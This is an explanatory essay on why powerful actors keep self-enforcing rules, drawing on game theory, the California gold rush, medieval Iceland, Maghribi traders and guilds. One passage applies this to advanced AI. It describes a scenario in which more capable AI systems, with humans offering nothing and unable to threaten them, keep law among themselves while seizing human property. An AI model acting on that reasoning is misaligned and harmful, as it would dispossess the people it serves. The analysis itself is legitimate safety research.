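# Self-enforcing law and property: why powerful actors accept them, and whether AI systems would

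## What it means for a rule to enforce itself

In most countries, police and courts enforce the law against people who steal cars and companies that break contracts. The police and judges themselves, and the ministers and generals above them, control the weapons and prisons, so nobody stronger could stop them if they decided to take a car. Yet in many places they don't, and governments often honor treaties and repay foreign loans although no world police force can make them. Economists, political scientists and historians have tried to explain why, and much of their work relies on the idea of a self-enforcing rule. A rule is self-enforcing if each party able to break it prefers to keep it, given what the others will do if someone breaks it.

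The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom a husband sets over his wife. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel prize lecture in economics, observed that adding a second guard only moves the problem, because the second guard needs a third, and so on. He saw several ways out. Some officials obey the rules out of conviction and have enough standing to make others obey. Voters can vote out the supervisors of corrupt officers, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to keep the officers honest. Or the guards can form a circle, in which guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz granted that the circle works only if watching a guard makes him behave. For that, guard 1 needs a means of punishing guard 3 and a reason to use it, which the circle alone does not provide.

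### Rules as equilibria

The economist Kaushik Basu describes laws as ink on paper in VoxDev's *The republic of beliefs* (2019). He argues that they have power because they change what people believe about one another's behavior. A driver stops for a police officer because she expects the courts to back him. The officer refrains from robbing her because he expects his colleagues to arrest him if he does, and they would arrest him because they expect trouble from their superiors if they don't. However long this chain gets, everyone in it acts on expectations about other people, and no one is held in place by an outside force.

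Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calls self-sustaining behavior of this kind a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own behavior while the others keep to theirs. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who studied unwritten understandings between firms and their workers, credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the insight that an equilibrium is a self-enforcing agreement. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, argued that such an agreement lasts only as long as each party believes that continuing it is better than ending it. In Telser's account, the parties judge for themselves whether someone has violated the terms, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement.

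Hurwicz objected to calling every Nash equilibrium self-enforcing, because an analyst who lists only the legal moves has assumed the enforcement that needs explaining. In poker, folding a weak hand may be the best legal play, but a player with a gun does better by taking the pot. Hurwicz instead analyzed the "true game", which contains every move the players can physically make, legal or illegal, with its actual consequences. For property, those moves include burglary, bribing the judge and staging a coup. A property rule enforces itself only if it is an equilibrium of the true game.

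A strong party can ignore a threat of punishment if carrying it out would leave the punisher worse off than letting the violation pass. Game theorists therefore look for behavior that remains an equilibrium even after someone has broken the rule, a property they call subgame perfection.

### The threat of breakdown, in numbers

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate (say, to trade and leave the other's goods alone) or to cheat. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both cheat, each gets P. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. When the parties meet only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, although both would prefer R.

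Repeated meetings can change this. Suppose each party cooperates until the other cheats, and from then on cheats forever. How well this threat works depends on the discount factor, a number δ between 0 and 1 that gives the value a party puts on next period's gain relative to the same gain today. (A chance that the relationship simply ends lowers δ in the same way that impatience does.) A party that goes on cooperating gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T once and P ever after. Cooperation is at least as good if

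$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The numerator of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus R−P, the loss in each later period. The threat is credible because once both parties expect cheating, neither gains by cooperating alone. It is also the harshest threat available in this game (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*), so a party too impatient to cooperate under it will not cooperate under a milder one.

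With T=5, R=3 and P=1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. For a party with a discount factor of 0.9, well above the threshold, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

Now suppose the parties are unequal, and the payoffs are those of the stronger party. The weaker party's contribution shrinks, perhaps because a machine can do most of the weaker party's work, until cooperation brings the stronger party only 1.2 per period. The threshold rises to 3.8/4, or 0.95. The stronger party is as patient as before, but it now gets 12 from cooperating and 14 from cheating, so it cheats. If R falls to P, the threshold is 1 and no patience below that suffices. A far-sighted party may then break the law even though it gives the future a lot of weight, because cheating would not reduce its future payoffs.

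People behave only partly as the formula predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 laboratory subjects and about 157,000 choices. In their first repeated game, 34% of subjects opened by cooperating where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 51% where it could. Among subjects who played a fifteenth game, the figures for that game were 17% and 53%. With experience, fewer people tried to cooperate where cooperation could not last, but only about half did so where it could. Meeting the threshold therefore seems necessary for lasting cooperation but not sufficient. Both players in these games faced the same payoffs, so the results offer little direct evidence about dealings between a strong party and a weak one.

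### Coordination and focal points

Nearly half the experienced subjects cheated even where cooperation could have held. This is consistent with the theory, because mutual cheating is also an equilibrium. The range of possible equilibria is enormous. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as it could guarantee itself on its own. Some of those outcomes are very lopsided, so a self-enforcing rule can be unfair. For example, a custom under which one village hands half its harvest to another can enforce itself.

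The equilibrium people reach depends on what they expect of each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare two experiments in which cooperation was an equilibrium. Cooperation was very common in one, where a lone cooperator lost only a third as much as joint cooperation was worth. It was rare in the other, where the lone cooperator lost eight times as much. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the wider data, in which people cooperate less when they would lose more by trusting the wrong partner.

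A coordination game is one in which the parties mainly want their choices to match. Take two herders who share a valley with a stream down the middle and a ridge farther west. If both treat the stream as the border, each gets 3. If both treat the ridge as the border, the eastern herder gets 4 and the western one gets 2. If they act on different borders, they fight and each gets 0. Either border is an equilibrium. The eastern herder would prefer the ridge, but as long as he expects his neighbor to defend the stream, crossing it gets him 0 instead of 3.

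And he does expect that, because the stream is the line everyone can see and the one their parents used. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point: people expect each other to choose it because it stands out. An existing boundary or a written constitution can be a focal point. Because a focal point works through expectations, it can keep a rule in place for generations after anyone last fought over it, but it can also fail quickly. Once the western herder starts to think that the ridge is the new border, defending the stream looks dangerous.

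Property in practice combines a prisoner's dilemma with a coordination game. A thief gains if nobody responds, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether anybody responds often depends on coordination, because few people want to confront a powerful thief alone.

### The commitment problem

The discussion so far has assumed that payoffs stay fixed. When one party's power is growing, however, its promises are subject to what theorists of conflict call the commitment problem. Mohseni (2026) explains in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that others have little reason to believe a growing power's promise to keep to the present bargain later. A rival whose relative power is declining may therefore choose to act before it becomes too weak.

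Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that both parties know R will drop from 3 to 1.2 on a certain date, and the stronger party's discount factor is 0.9. After that date the stronger party will cheat. Even a sincere promise not to cheat doesn't change the payoffs it will face then. In theory, cooperation also breaks down before the date. In the last period before it, the weaker party can't deter cheating by threatening to end cooperation, because cooperation is about to end anyway, so the stronger party may as well cheat one period early. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Laboratory subjects follow this logic only partly. In the experiments with a known last round that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, cooperation typically starts much higher and collapses toward the end. The problem is also less severe when the date is uncertain. But a party that sees its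 position eroding still has a reason to fight early, even though fighting hurts both sides, or to demand something now that will keep its value later, such as weapons or a veto.

The rule itself may cause the erosion. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* argues that an institution can set off processes that lead to its own demise, and that the idea of a self-enforcing equilibrium does not by itself explain this. One example would be a peace that lets one side grow rich and arm itself.

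### Who does the punishing

A party can protect itself through leverage, meaning what it can withhold from another party or inflict on it. Mohseni distinguishes these two sources of leverage in the case of humans and AI, but the distinction applies generally. In the formula, a useful contribution lowers the threshold by raising R, and an ability to do damage after a breakdown lowers it by reducing P.

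The other kind of protection comes from third parties who punish whoever attacks, so the victim needs no leverage. Panther (1998), in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, makes the same distinction between control by the second party to a dealing and control by third parties. The table applies the formula to a few cases. T is 5 throughout, and all payoffs are the stronger party's.

| Situation of the weaker party | R | P | Lowest discount factor that sustains the rule |
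|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes a lot | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Contributes little | 1.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Contributes little, but can do lasting damage | 1.2 | −3 | 0.475 |
| Contributes nothing and can do no damage | 1 | 1 | none below 1 |
| Contributes nothing and can do no damage, but others punish its attacker | 1 | −3 | 0.5 |

The bottom row matters most for weak parties. In that row, a party that has nothing to offer and cannot retaliate is as safe as a valuable trading partner is in the top row, provided that outsiders punish whoever attacks it.

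This proviso is hard to meet because it depends on conditions the victim doesn't control. Outsiders have to learn about the attack, and they need a reason to take on the burden of punishing it, usually including some confidence that others will join them. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of models of cooperation in big groups, stresses how much depends on what information people have and which punishments are feasible. Most importantly, outsiders have to see the attack as a breach of a rule they care about. Traders who would fight to defend each other's warehouses may do nothing when one of them robs a stranger.

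These questions now arise about AI systems because companies are trying to build systems that could outdo humans at nearly all work, and some writers hope that law would keep humans safe even then. Mohseni traces one version of this hope to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that humans could live on income from what they own, under a law that all parties accept. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) and the essay *The case for AI property rights* both argue that AI systems would have more reason to keep the peace if they had property rights of their own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI agents that enforce the law, which raises Juvenal's question of who guards the guards. Supporting the hope would require showing that AI systems able to break the law would each prefer to keep it, given how the other AI systems would respond. This would have to stay true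 as their power grows, and after humans have little left to offer or to threaten with. The AI systems would also have to treat taking human property as a breach of the same rule that protects their own, since they could keep strict law among themselves and still take everything humans have.

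## Property among people of roughly equal strength, without a state

Two people who could badly hurt each other have a reason to settle who gets what without fighting, even if they dislike each other and no court exists. If both know in advance who will back down, neither gets injured. Biologists modeled this mathematically for animals competing over territory, and economists have used the model to explain how people could have had property before they had governments.

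### Why intruders back down

The model is the hawk–dove game. Two parties want the same thing, which is worth 4 to either of them. Each can play hawk, which means fighting until one side is injured, or dove, which means sharing with another dove and retreating from a hawk. An injured party loses 10. Two equally strong hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, so each loses 3 on average.

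| A party's own choice | Payoff if the other plays hawk | Payoff if the other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If nothing distinguishes the parties, the stable outcome is for each to play hawk 40% of the time. A hawk then expects 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4, which is 1.2. A dove expects 0.6 × 2, also 1.2, so nobody gains by switching. If both always played dove, each would get 2; fights account for the 0.8 difference.

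Now suppose both parties can see which of them got there first, and they follow the convention that the owner fights and the intruder yields. The owner keeps 4 and the intruder gets 0, so someone who is the owner half the time averages 2. Neither gains by deviating, because an intruder who attacks expects −3 instead of 0, and an owner who offers to share gets 2 instead of 4.

The opposite convention, under which owners always give way to intruders, would also be an equilibrium. Kimbrough (2011), in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, reviews reasons why conventions might favor possessors instead. People may fight harder to keep a thing than to acquire it, and holding something valuable may be a sign of having won earlier fights. Possession is also easy to see, which makes it a good focal point.

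Individuals can get more or less than the average of 2. A latecomer who never owns anything gets 0 every time, less than the 1.2 he would get if nobody respected ownership. He yields anyway because attacking an owner who will fight would leave him worse off than yielding.

The convention depends on the parties being about equally strong. If the prize is worth 4, defeat means a loss of 10, and the intruder wins with probability p, he can expect 4p − 10(1−p) from attacking. This is positive once p exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. The threshold falls as the prize grows. It is 50% for a prize of 10, and for a larger prize even equals have a reason to attack.

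The owner's side has a weakness too. Once an attack has begun, an owner with even odds expects −3 from fighting and 0 from leaving, so a calculating owner would leave. To be deterred, the intruder has to believe that the owner will fight anyway, from anger or habit, or that the neighbors will join in.

### The California diggings

In January 1848 a carpenter named James Marshall found gold at a sawmill he was building for John Sutter, a rancher in northern California. The next month the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican mining law and put nothing in its place. His soldiers earned $7 a month, and many deserted for the mines. Congress passed no mining law that mattered to California until 1866, so the miners were trespassing on federal land that nobody was guarding.

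Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, used these conditions to test a theory of how property begins. Land that is open to everyone attracts miners until the average miner earns no more there than he could elsewhere. By then crowding has eliminated the land's rent, the income it yields beyond what the labor could earn in other work. Keeping some people out would preserve that rent, but negotiating an agreement and guarding the plots is costly. Umbeck assumed that these costs rise more slowly than the value of the land, which implies that people will agree on exclusive rights once the land becomes valuable enough.

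The timing of the miners' codes fits this explanation. In 1848 nearly 10,000 people mined for gold, almost all of them armed, yet observers reported little violence. Umbeck found no agreement from that year giving a man his own plot of gold land. Gold was plentiful, and moving upstream was easier than fighting. In 1849 about 40,000 people arrived at San Francisco by boat, and the miners began to hold meetings and write codes. At Nevada City each man could hold a plot thirty feet square. The code for Jackass Gulch allowed plots a hundred feet square and had a jury of five settle disputes. A miner there lost his claim if he stayed away for five days when there was water to work it, unless he was sick or had another good reason.

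Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these codes, from perhaps 40% of all the districts, and in every case the miners had decided the terms by majority vote. He thought they voted because, among men about equally able to shoot each other, the larger side would win a fight, so a vote produced the same result without the deaths. On one river bar, the early arrivals had taken large claims, but a crowd of newcomers later called a meeting and cut every claim to forty feet, and the owners had to submit.

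Umbeck later extended the argument to the size of claims. As Kimbrough summarizes it, each miner would get the amount of land he could have won by fighting, so equally strong men would get plots of equal size on uniform ground and smaller plots where the ground was richer. The 1856 code for Kelsey fits this fairly well, allowing claims of 150 by 60 feet on ground that others had already worked but only 100 by 50 in newly discovered ravines. However, miners who wanted equal shares would also have made claims smaller on richer ground, so we can't tell from this pattern whether force or fairness set the sizes.

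McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, doubts that force explains the miners' codes. One objection, that Americans almost never fought each other over claims, is weak because miners in Umbeck's model avoid fights whose outcome they can foresee. McDowell's better objection is that Umbeck counted the mining time lost to fighting but not the risk of being killed by armed opponents. McDowell traces the codes to customs older than the miners' meetings. Tools left in a hole meant that its digger was coming back, and the first codes set claims at about the size of such a hole, 10 to 15 feet on a side.

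Similar rules have appeared in gold rushes among people who knew nothing of California, so American ideals can't be the whole explanation. McDowell credits geology, because when gold lies near the surface and anyone with simple tools can dig it, a landowner would need armed guards around the clock to keep the crowds out. This explanation also depends partly on force. It seems most likely that the balance of force ruled out some arrangements, such as a few men holding all the good ground, and that custom determined which of the others people adopted.

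### How secure the claims were

Umbeck argued that miners must have trusted their rights, because they paid thousands of dollars for the richer claims and built ditches that took months or years to pay off. However, *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright 2012) reports that the most common way to get a claim was to "jump" it, taking over a claim whose holder had supposedly abandoned it. The codes allowed this. Of 52 codes written between 1850 and 1852, all limited claim size and 42 required the holder to work his claim, but only four defined abandonment. A miner who came back to find a stranger digging had to show that he had obeyed the work rules, and proving that he had been there first was not enough. *Order Without Law?* (Clay and Wright 2004) describes the result as chronic insecurity and litigation.

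Miners accepted this because they were racing to find a small number of rich deposits. Most claims turned out poor, and a man defending one this month might be looking for another the next. Men without claims could also vote at the meetings, and they had no reason to let the first arrivals keep the whole district. The hawk–dove convention benefits everyone equally only if people take turns as owner and intruder, as the miners more or less did.

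McDowell compares an early mining claim to an armchair in a coffee shop. A customer can leave a coat on it and go for another cup, but if he is gone too long somebody else will sit down. Clay and Wright's evidence is consistent with Umbeck's main finding that armed strangers made rules and largely kept them without a state. But it shows that the rules protected a man while he dug, and gave very little protection to someone who wanted to hold land idle until its price rose.

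It is less clear how much miners helped one another. Umbeck says that they joined in driving off jumpers as long as the holder had followed the code, whereas Kimbrough reads the history as showing little such help. Kimbrough also built a computer simulation in which agents search a grid for a resource. Each agent has a fixed disposition that determines whether it invades other agents' claims, defends its own, and helps defend those of others. More successful dispositions spread. Claims became less secure when the resource was scarce or unevenly spread, and agents rarely defended other agents' claims under any conditions. A simulation can't establish what miners did, but the result is discouraging for anyone who needs outsiders to protect them. Threatening to boycott a jumper would also have had little effect, because miners were always moving on.

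The convention also fails when people disagree about who owns something. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, studied California's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s, when property rights were extremely uncertain. The two sides could have used enforceable contracts to reduce the damage, but they rarely did.

### Theft and trade in the laboratory

We can't tell from the gold rush whether property needs the threat of force, because nearly everyone was armed. Laboratory experiments can remove that threat. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) set up a small economy with no outside enforcement, where people could gain by specializing and trading but could also freely take each other's goods. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a classroom version in which students boldly took items from each other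 while scolding one another in a chat room for not playing fair.

Property emerged in some groups but not in others. It emerged when subjects formed groups, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded the other members that avoiding theft would benefit everyone, and acted on that. In some treatments the experimenters also let subjects pay for private protection, which on average tended to make outcomes worse, a surprising result if one thinks property starts with guarding.

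In a follow-up by Kimbrough, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, human subjects without property protection developed a convention of "mutual taking" in five of six sessions. Each let the other take goods, which turned theft into trade. Kimbrough had programmed software agents to behave as human subjects had when their property was protected, and used them to predict what people would do without protection. The prediction failed because the agents lacked this convention. When he made it available to them, they adopted it and matched the human results again.

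Other experiments had similarly mixed results. Powell and Wilson put people in a lawless setting modeled on Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, and Kimbrough reports that some of them resisted the temptation to plunder. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let subjects give, take, or resist a taking at a cost to both sides. Many started by taking and moved over time to voluntary giving in return for gifts. But in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found that groups with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at building the relationships they needed for long-distance trade.

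These experiments suggest that people can create property by talking and keeping their word, without violence or the threat of it. They are weaker evidence about robbery between unequals, because the people being robbed had something to offer in trade and the subjects played for laboratory stakes.

### Iceland, where the strong became fewer

The mining camps were too short-lived to show what happens if some people slowly grow stronger than the rest. For more than three centuries from about 930, medieval Iceland had an assembly, courts and a detailed body of law, but no king, army or police. Free farmers attached themselves to chieftains and could in principle leave one for another. Someone who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself, with help from his kin and chieftain. A loser who refused to comply could become an outlaw, whom anyone was free to kill.

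The economist David Friedman has argued that this private system of enforcement worked better than its reputation suggests. One of his reasons is that a victim could transfer his legal claim, so a poor man who couldn't make a powerful neighbor pay could sell or give the claim to someone who could. This protects the weak only if some strong man wants the claim and is willing to confront the offender, and such a man is harder to find when there are fewer rival strongmen.

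Chieftaincies were also property that people could inherit, sell or give away, and by the early thirteenth century a handful of families had gathered most of them. A farmer who disliked his chieftain now had few others to choose from. The families fought one another for decades, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king. Critics of the stateless order see this as the natural result of having nobody to stop the strong from combining. Its defenders can answer that it had lasted a very long time, and that the Norwegian king helped to wreck it by backing chieftains who served him. Both could be right. But rules that rely on rival strongmen to check each other need something to keep those rivals from buying each other out, and Iceland had nothing that could.

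### The people outside the bargain

In California this inequality existed from the start. McDowell found that Americans there rarely fought each other over claims but did use force to expel other ethnic groups. Eight of the 52 early codes that Clay and Wright examined restricted foreign miners. In gold rushes elsewhere, there was also little violence except between miners of different tribes or ethnicities.

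In April 1850 the state legislature also acted against foreign miners, imposing a tax of $20 a month on every miner who was not a citizen. Those who didn't pay could be evicted. The tax helped drive Mexican and Chilean miners out of the diggings despite their skill. Clay and Wright note that miners thought it a great advantage to have a Chilean in their party. The legislature repealed the tax the following year, after merchants and newspaper editors protested. The merchants presumably missed their customers, so people who profited from the foreign miners' presence gave them some protection. In 1852 the tax came back at a lower rate, $3 a month according to Umbeck, and Chinese miners paid most of it.

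The miners didn't apply the rule favoring the first possessor to Native Californians, who had lived on the land before any of the miners came. Native people briefly had some bargaining power as workers. Early traders cheated them by measuring each ounce of their gold against a much heavier weight, but according to Umbeck, competition for their labor had raised their pay to about $20 a day by the autumn of 1848, roughly what white miners earned. That bargaining power didn't protect them in the years that followed, when miners and militias massacred Native people and the state compensated miners for the cost of fighting them.

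The hawk–dove arithmetic explains why the same men could respect a stranger's pick and shovel and still drive whole communities off their land. A lone American miner was a dangerous opponent, and he had a vote at the meeting. A large armed group attacking a small one could expect to win far more than 71% of the time and then divide the land among its members. Some miners may also have felt bound by fairness, but they seldom extended it beyond their own group.

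Rough equality of force therefore does not protect a party that can neither reward nor punish the strong, however much that party owns. Sutter was close to this position. In 1847 he had 12,000 cattle and at least 10,000 sheep. When the rush began, he asked miners near the sawmill for up to half of the gold they found, and at first they paid him something. He later reduced his share to a third, then gave it up in the summer of 1848, when a party from Oregon refused to pay. Umbeck records that miners eventually took almost everything he had.

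## Reputation among medieval traders and the exclusion of outsiders

Merchants who trade with the same towns for thirty years have more to lose from a boycott than California's miners did. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa and Sicily, whom historians call the Maghribi traders, shipped flax, pepper and oil around the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid a voyage by sending his pepper to an agent in Palermo. But he couldn't watch the sale, so the agent could report a lower price than he got and keep the difference, or disappear with the goods.

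The economist Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that the traders solved this problem mainly by sharing news about agents and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated a member of the group. Economists often cite his account as proof that complex trade can work without a state to enforce contracts. The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie read the same letters and concluded that no such system existed.

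### Why an agent would stay honest

In Greif's account, a merchant pays his agent more than the agent could earn elsewhere. Suppose this premium is 5 a year and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. The premiums he would lose from next year on are worth 5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 45, to him today. If he steals goods worth 60 and only the victim dismisses him, he gains 15. If he works for two merchants on these terms and both dismiss him, he loses 90, which is more than he stole.

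However, a boycott deters the agent only if he cannot rob both merchants at once. If he held goods worth 60 from each of them, he could take 120 and lose only 90. A third merchant who also employed him, but had no goods with him at the time, would raise the loss to 135. A boycott therefore has to include more merchants than the agent can rob at once.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that a merchant who has lost nothing himself still has reason to refuse a capable agent who cheated someone else, because a known cheat costs more to keep honest. If two merchants are willing to employ an agent, each must pay him a premium of at least 3.33 to deter a theft of 60, because losing both premiums would then cost him 60. If only one merchant will employ a known cheat, that merchant must pay the full premium of 6.67 himself. Hiring someone with a clean record is cheaper, so he joins the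 boycott even if he feels no loyalty to the victim.

This reasoning depends on what merchants expect of each other. If each expected the others to overlook the theft, the cheat would have as much to lose as any other agent, and nobody would have a reason to avoid him. Greif thinks twelfth-century Genoese merchants had roughly these expectations and relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with his agents.

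### What the Geniza letters show

Nearly everything known about the Maghribi traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue for discarded writings that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents concerning the eleventh-century merchants. Most are letters, and only 26 are court documents.

*Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) argues that the traders relied mainly on the law. They usually set up partnerships with deeds drawn up in court. To prove a debt, one merchant from Tunisia had a court certify all the letters from his dead partner and prepared three copies. Jewish courts could also hand a debtor over to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make people pay.

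Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. His question was whether a court could stop a distant agent from cheating, and he found at most four disputes of that kind between Maghribis in Edwards and Ogilvie's references. In one of them, a trader in Alexandria waited about ten years for an account from his partner and turned to the court only after hearing that the man was in Fustat. But a small number of lawsuits can't show that the courts were weak because, as Greif acknowledges, if agents had feared the courts, few would have cheated and there would have been few cases.

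Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that word of a theft could spread fast enough to deter anyone. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Accusations were often false, or at least contested, and one trader in Palermo told his partner that he had ignored what people said about the partner when they went into business together. Greif answers that not every merchant had to hear of every theft, as long as merchants could ask about an agent before hiring him. About 15% of the letters' content concerns other traders' behavior. By contrast, a historian who studied thousands of letters in a sixteenth-century Genoese archive found none that told outsiders the details of a deal.

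Edwards and Ogilvie agree with Greif that some traders suffered when others heard accusations against them, but disagree with him about how much. In 1055 a trader in Jerusalem named Abun complained to a correspondent, Hayyim, that everyone was saying he had taken a Maghribi gentleman's money. In earlier work, Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abun. Edwards and Ogilvie could find only one merchant who had stopped answering Abun's letters. He lived in Fustat, and the two were doing business again within four years. Edwards and Ogilvie also took Abun's mention of a "court" to mean that someone had accused him before a judge. According to Greif, the word in the original is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered. He also quotes a later letter in which Abun says that nobody in the region will go into partnership with him. Greif's reading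 of the word seems more convincing, and Abun clearly lost business, but the boycott in Sicily is only a guess based on Hayyim having family there.

In another case, from about 1040, a merchant in Egypt accused Yahya, a trader in Tunisia, of holding back money. Yahya reported that people had turned hostile and that his father's debtors had agreed among themselves not to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that this happened after a power of attorney arrived from Egypt, and that a judge stopped it. Greif points out that the accuser had appealed to the court several times without success, and that he threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. The case is weaker evidence for a boycott than it looks, because the debtors saved money by punishing Yahya, whereas a merchant who turned away a good agent would have made a sacrifice, at least in the short run.

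The two positions have moved closer together. In the 2012 revision of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some of the traders had formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Goldberg (2012), a historian of the Geniza merchants, describes them as using both gossip and legal mechanisms. The documents establish that people outside a dispute sometimes punished the accused, and that traders went to court. We can't learn from the documents which threat kept most agents honest, since an agent who never cheated left no record of what he feared.

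The two threats may also have worked together. According to Greif, the Jewish court could impose few penalties without help from the Muslim authorities or the community. But a hearing made cheating public and helped define what counted as cheating, so other merchants knew whom to avoid.

### A judge with a list of names

A court of this sort might be enough even among strangers. In the thirteenth century, merchants from all over western Europe met at a cycle of fairs in Champagne, in northeastern France. Any two of them might meet only once, and gossip couldn't cover everyone. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) proposes that private judges solved this problem by keeping records of who had cheated.

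In their model, a trader pays the judge a fee to look up a possible partner before dealing with him. He has a reason to pay, because he can't sue later if he skips this step. If the partner cheats him, he can bring a case, and the judge may award damages. The judge has no bailiffs, so the loser can refuse to pay. If he does, the judge records the unpaid debt, and future partners who look up the loser will not deal with him honestly.

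Suppose each fair brings a merchant a profit of 10, and his discount factor from one fair to the next is 0.9. Being on the list would cost him 90 in discounted future profits, so he will pay damages of up to 90 to stay off it, but he will pay nothing if this fair is his last.

The scheme is attractive because traders don't need to know much. Each asks the judge about one person at a time, and the judge keeps track of everyone else. Milgrom and colleagues list the burdens it still places on people: behaving honestly, punishing violators, finding out about others, giving evidence and paying judgments. The judge also has to be honest. He could take a bribe to leave a name off the list, or threaten to list an honest trader who doesn't pay him. The fees he expects to earn from a good reputation give him a reason not to, provided that traders would find out.

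The model is coherent, but it probably doesn't describe the Champagne fairs, the best-known supposed example of strangers trading under private law. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) concluded that public institutions enforced contracts there. According to a 2015 summary of their case on the website Naked Capitalism, the fairs had a public court and no private judges. The fairs' success and decline also depended on the policies of the local rulers.

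### Making a ruler keep his promises

A ruler who protects merchants can also rob them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in a 1994 paper that a merchant guild could prevent this by threatening that all its members would stop trading with him.

Suppose a ruler collects 2 a year in taxes from each of 50 foreign merchants, and his discount factor is 0.9. He sees a cargo worth 30. If he seizes it and only its owner stays away, the ruler loses future taxes worth 18, for a net gain of 12. If all 50 merchants stay away, he loses 900. A single merchant's departure may cost him less than 18, because another trader may take over the business.

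Each merchant has a strong incentive to break an embargo. When the others leave, goods become scarce in the ruler's port, prices rise, and the ruler can offer special terms to anyone who comes back. The association therefore needs a way to punish its members. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an alliance of mostly German trading towns, stopped trading with Flanders and threatened to expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. The embargo lasted two years and ended with the merchants' privileges in Bruges restored and extended.

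According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, the Maghribis also refused to trade with Sicily until its ruler dropped an extra tariff. The traders had no army, but they had leverage because the ruler could not easily replace their business. Lenders later tried something similar against governments that did not repay them.

### Why the group needs a boundary

Merchants avoid honest strangers for the same reason they avoid known cheats. A stranger doesn't expect other members of the group to hire him later, so he has little to lose by stealing. In the earlier example, a merchant would have to pay him 6.67, the same as the cheat. Greif uses this logic to explain why the Maghribis so rarely employed Muslims as agents, although they dealt with them constantly in other ways. Edwards and Ogilvie gave many examples of partnerships between Maghribis and Muslims, but when Greif checked the references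 in their later article, he counted between six and ten Muslim agents and partners, in documents that mention at least 550 Maghribi ones.

Letting in more outsiders would have weakened the threat of a boycott against insiders. If an agent could rob his Maghribi employer and then find equally good work with merchants who had not heard about it, or didn't care, he would lose nothing from a boycott. Members also have to know who belongs to the group, because otherwise they can't tell whose complaint should count.

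A group that relies on reputation could admit anyone willing to start small and build up a record, so it doesn't need to exclude people by sex or religion. Ogilvie's book *The European Guilds* (2019) documents how seldom guilds did this. Across Europe, guilds of merchants and craftsmen commonly refused to admit women, Jews, migrants, people born out of wedlock and people too poor to pay the entrance fee. Many guilds let a master's widow carry on his business, usually under restrictions, while barring other women from the same trade. The widows' work is evidence against the view that guilds kept women out because women lacked the skill or couldn't be trusted to follow the rules.

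A better explanation is that members were protecting their rents. With less competition as sellers and employers, they could charge higher prices and pay lower wages to the people the guild kept out. In the part of southwestern Germany that Ogilvie has studied most closely, the weavers' guild pushed for limits on the pay of spinners, most of whom were women. Rulers often enforced such privileges in return for money or political support, and wider legal restrictions on women and Jews made them easier to exclude.

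These rents could discourage cheating, because a member who earns more than he could elsewhere has more to lose from expulsion, as does an agent who is paid a premium. That is one defense of guilds, but a premium of 5 deters theft equally well whether the merchant or an underpaid spinner pays for it, and the spinner had no say.

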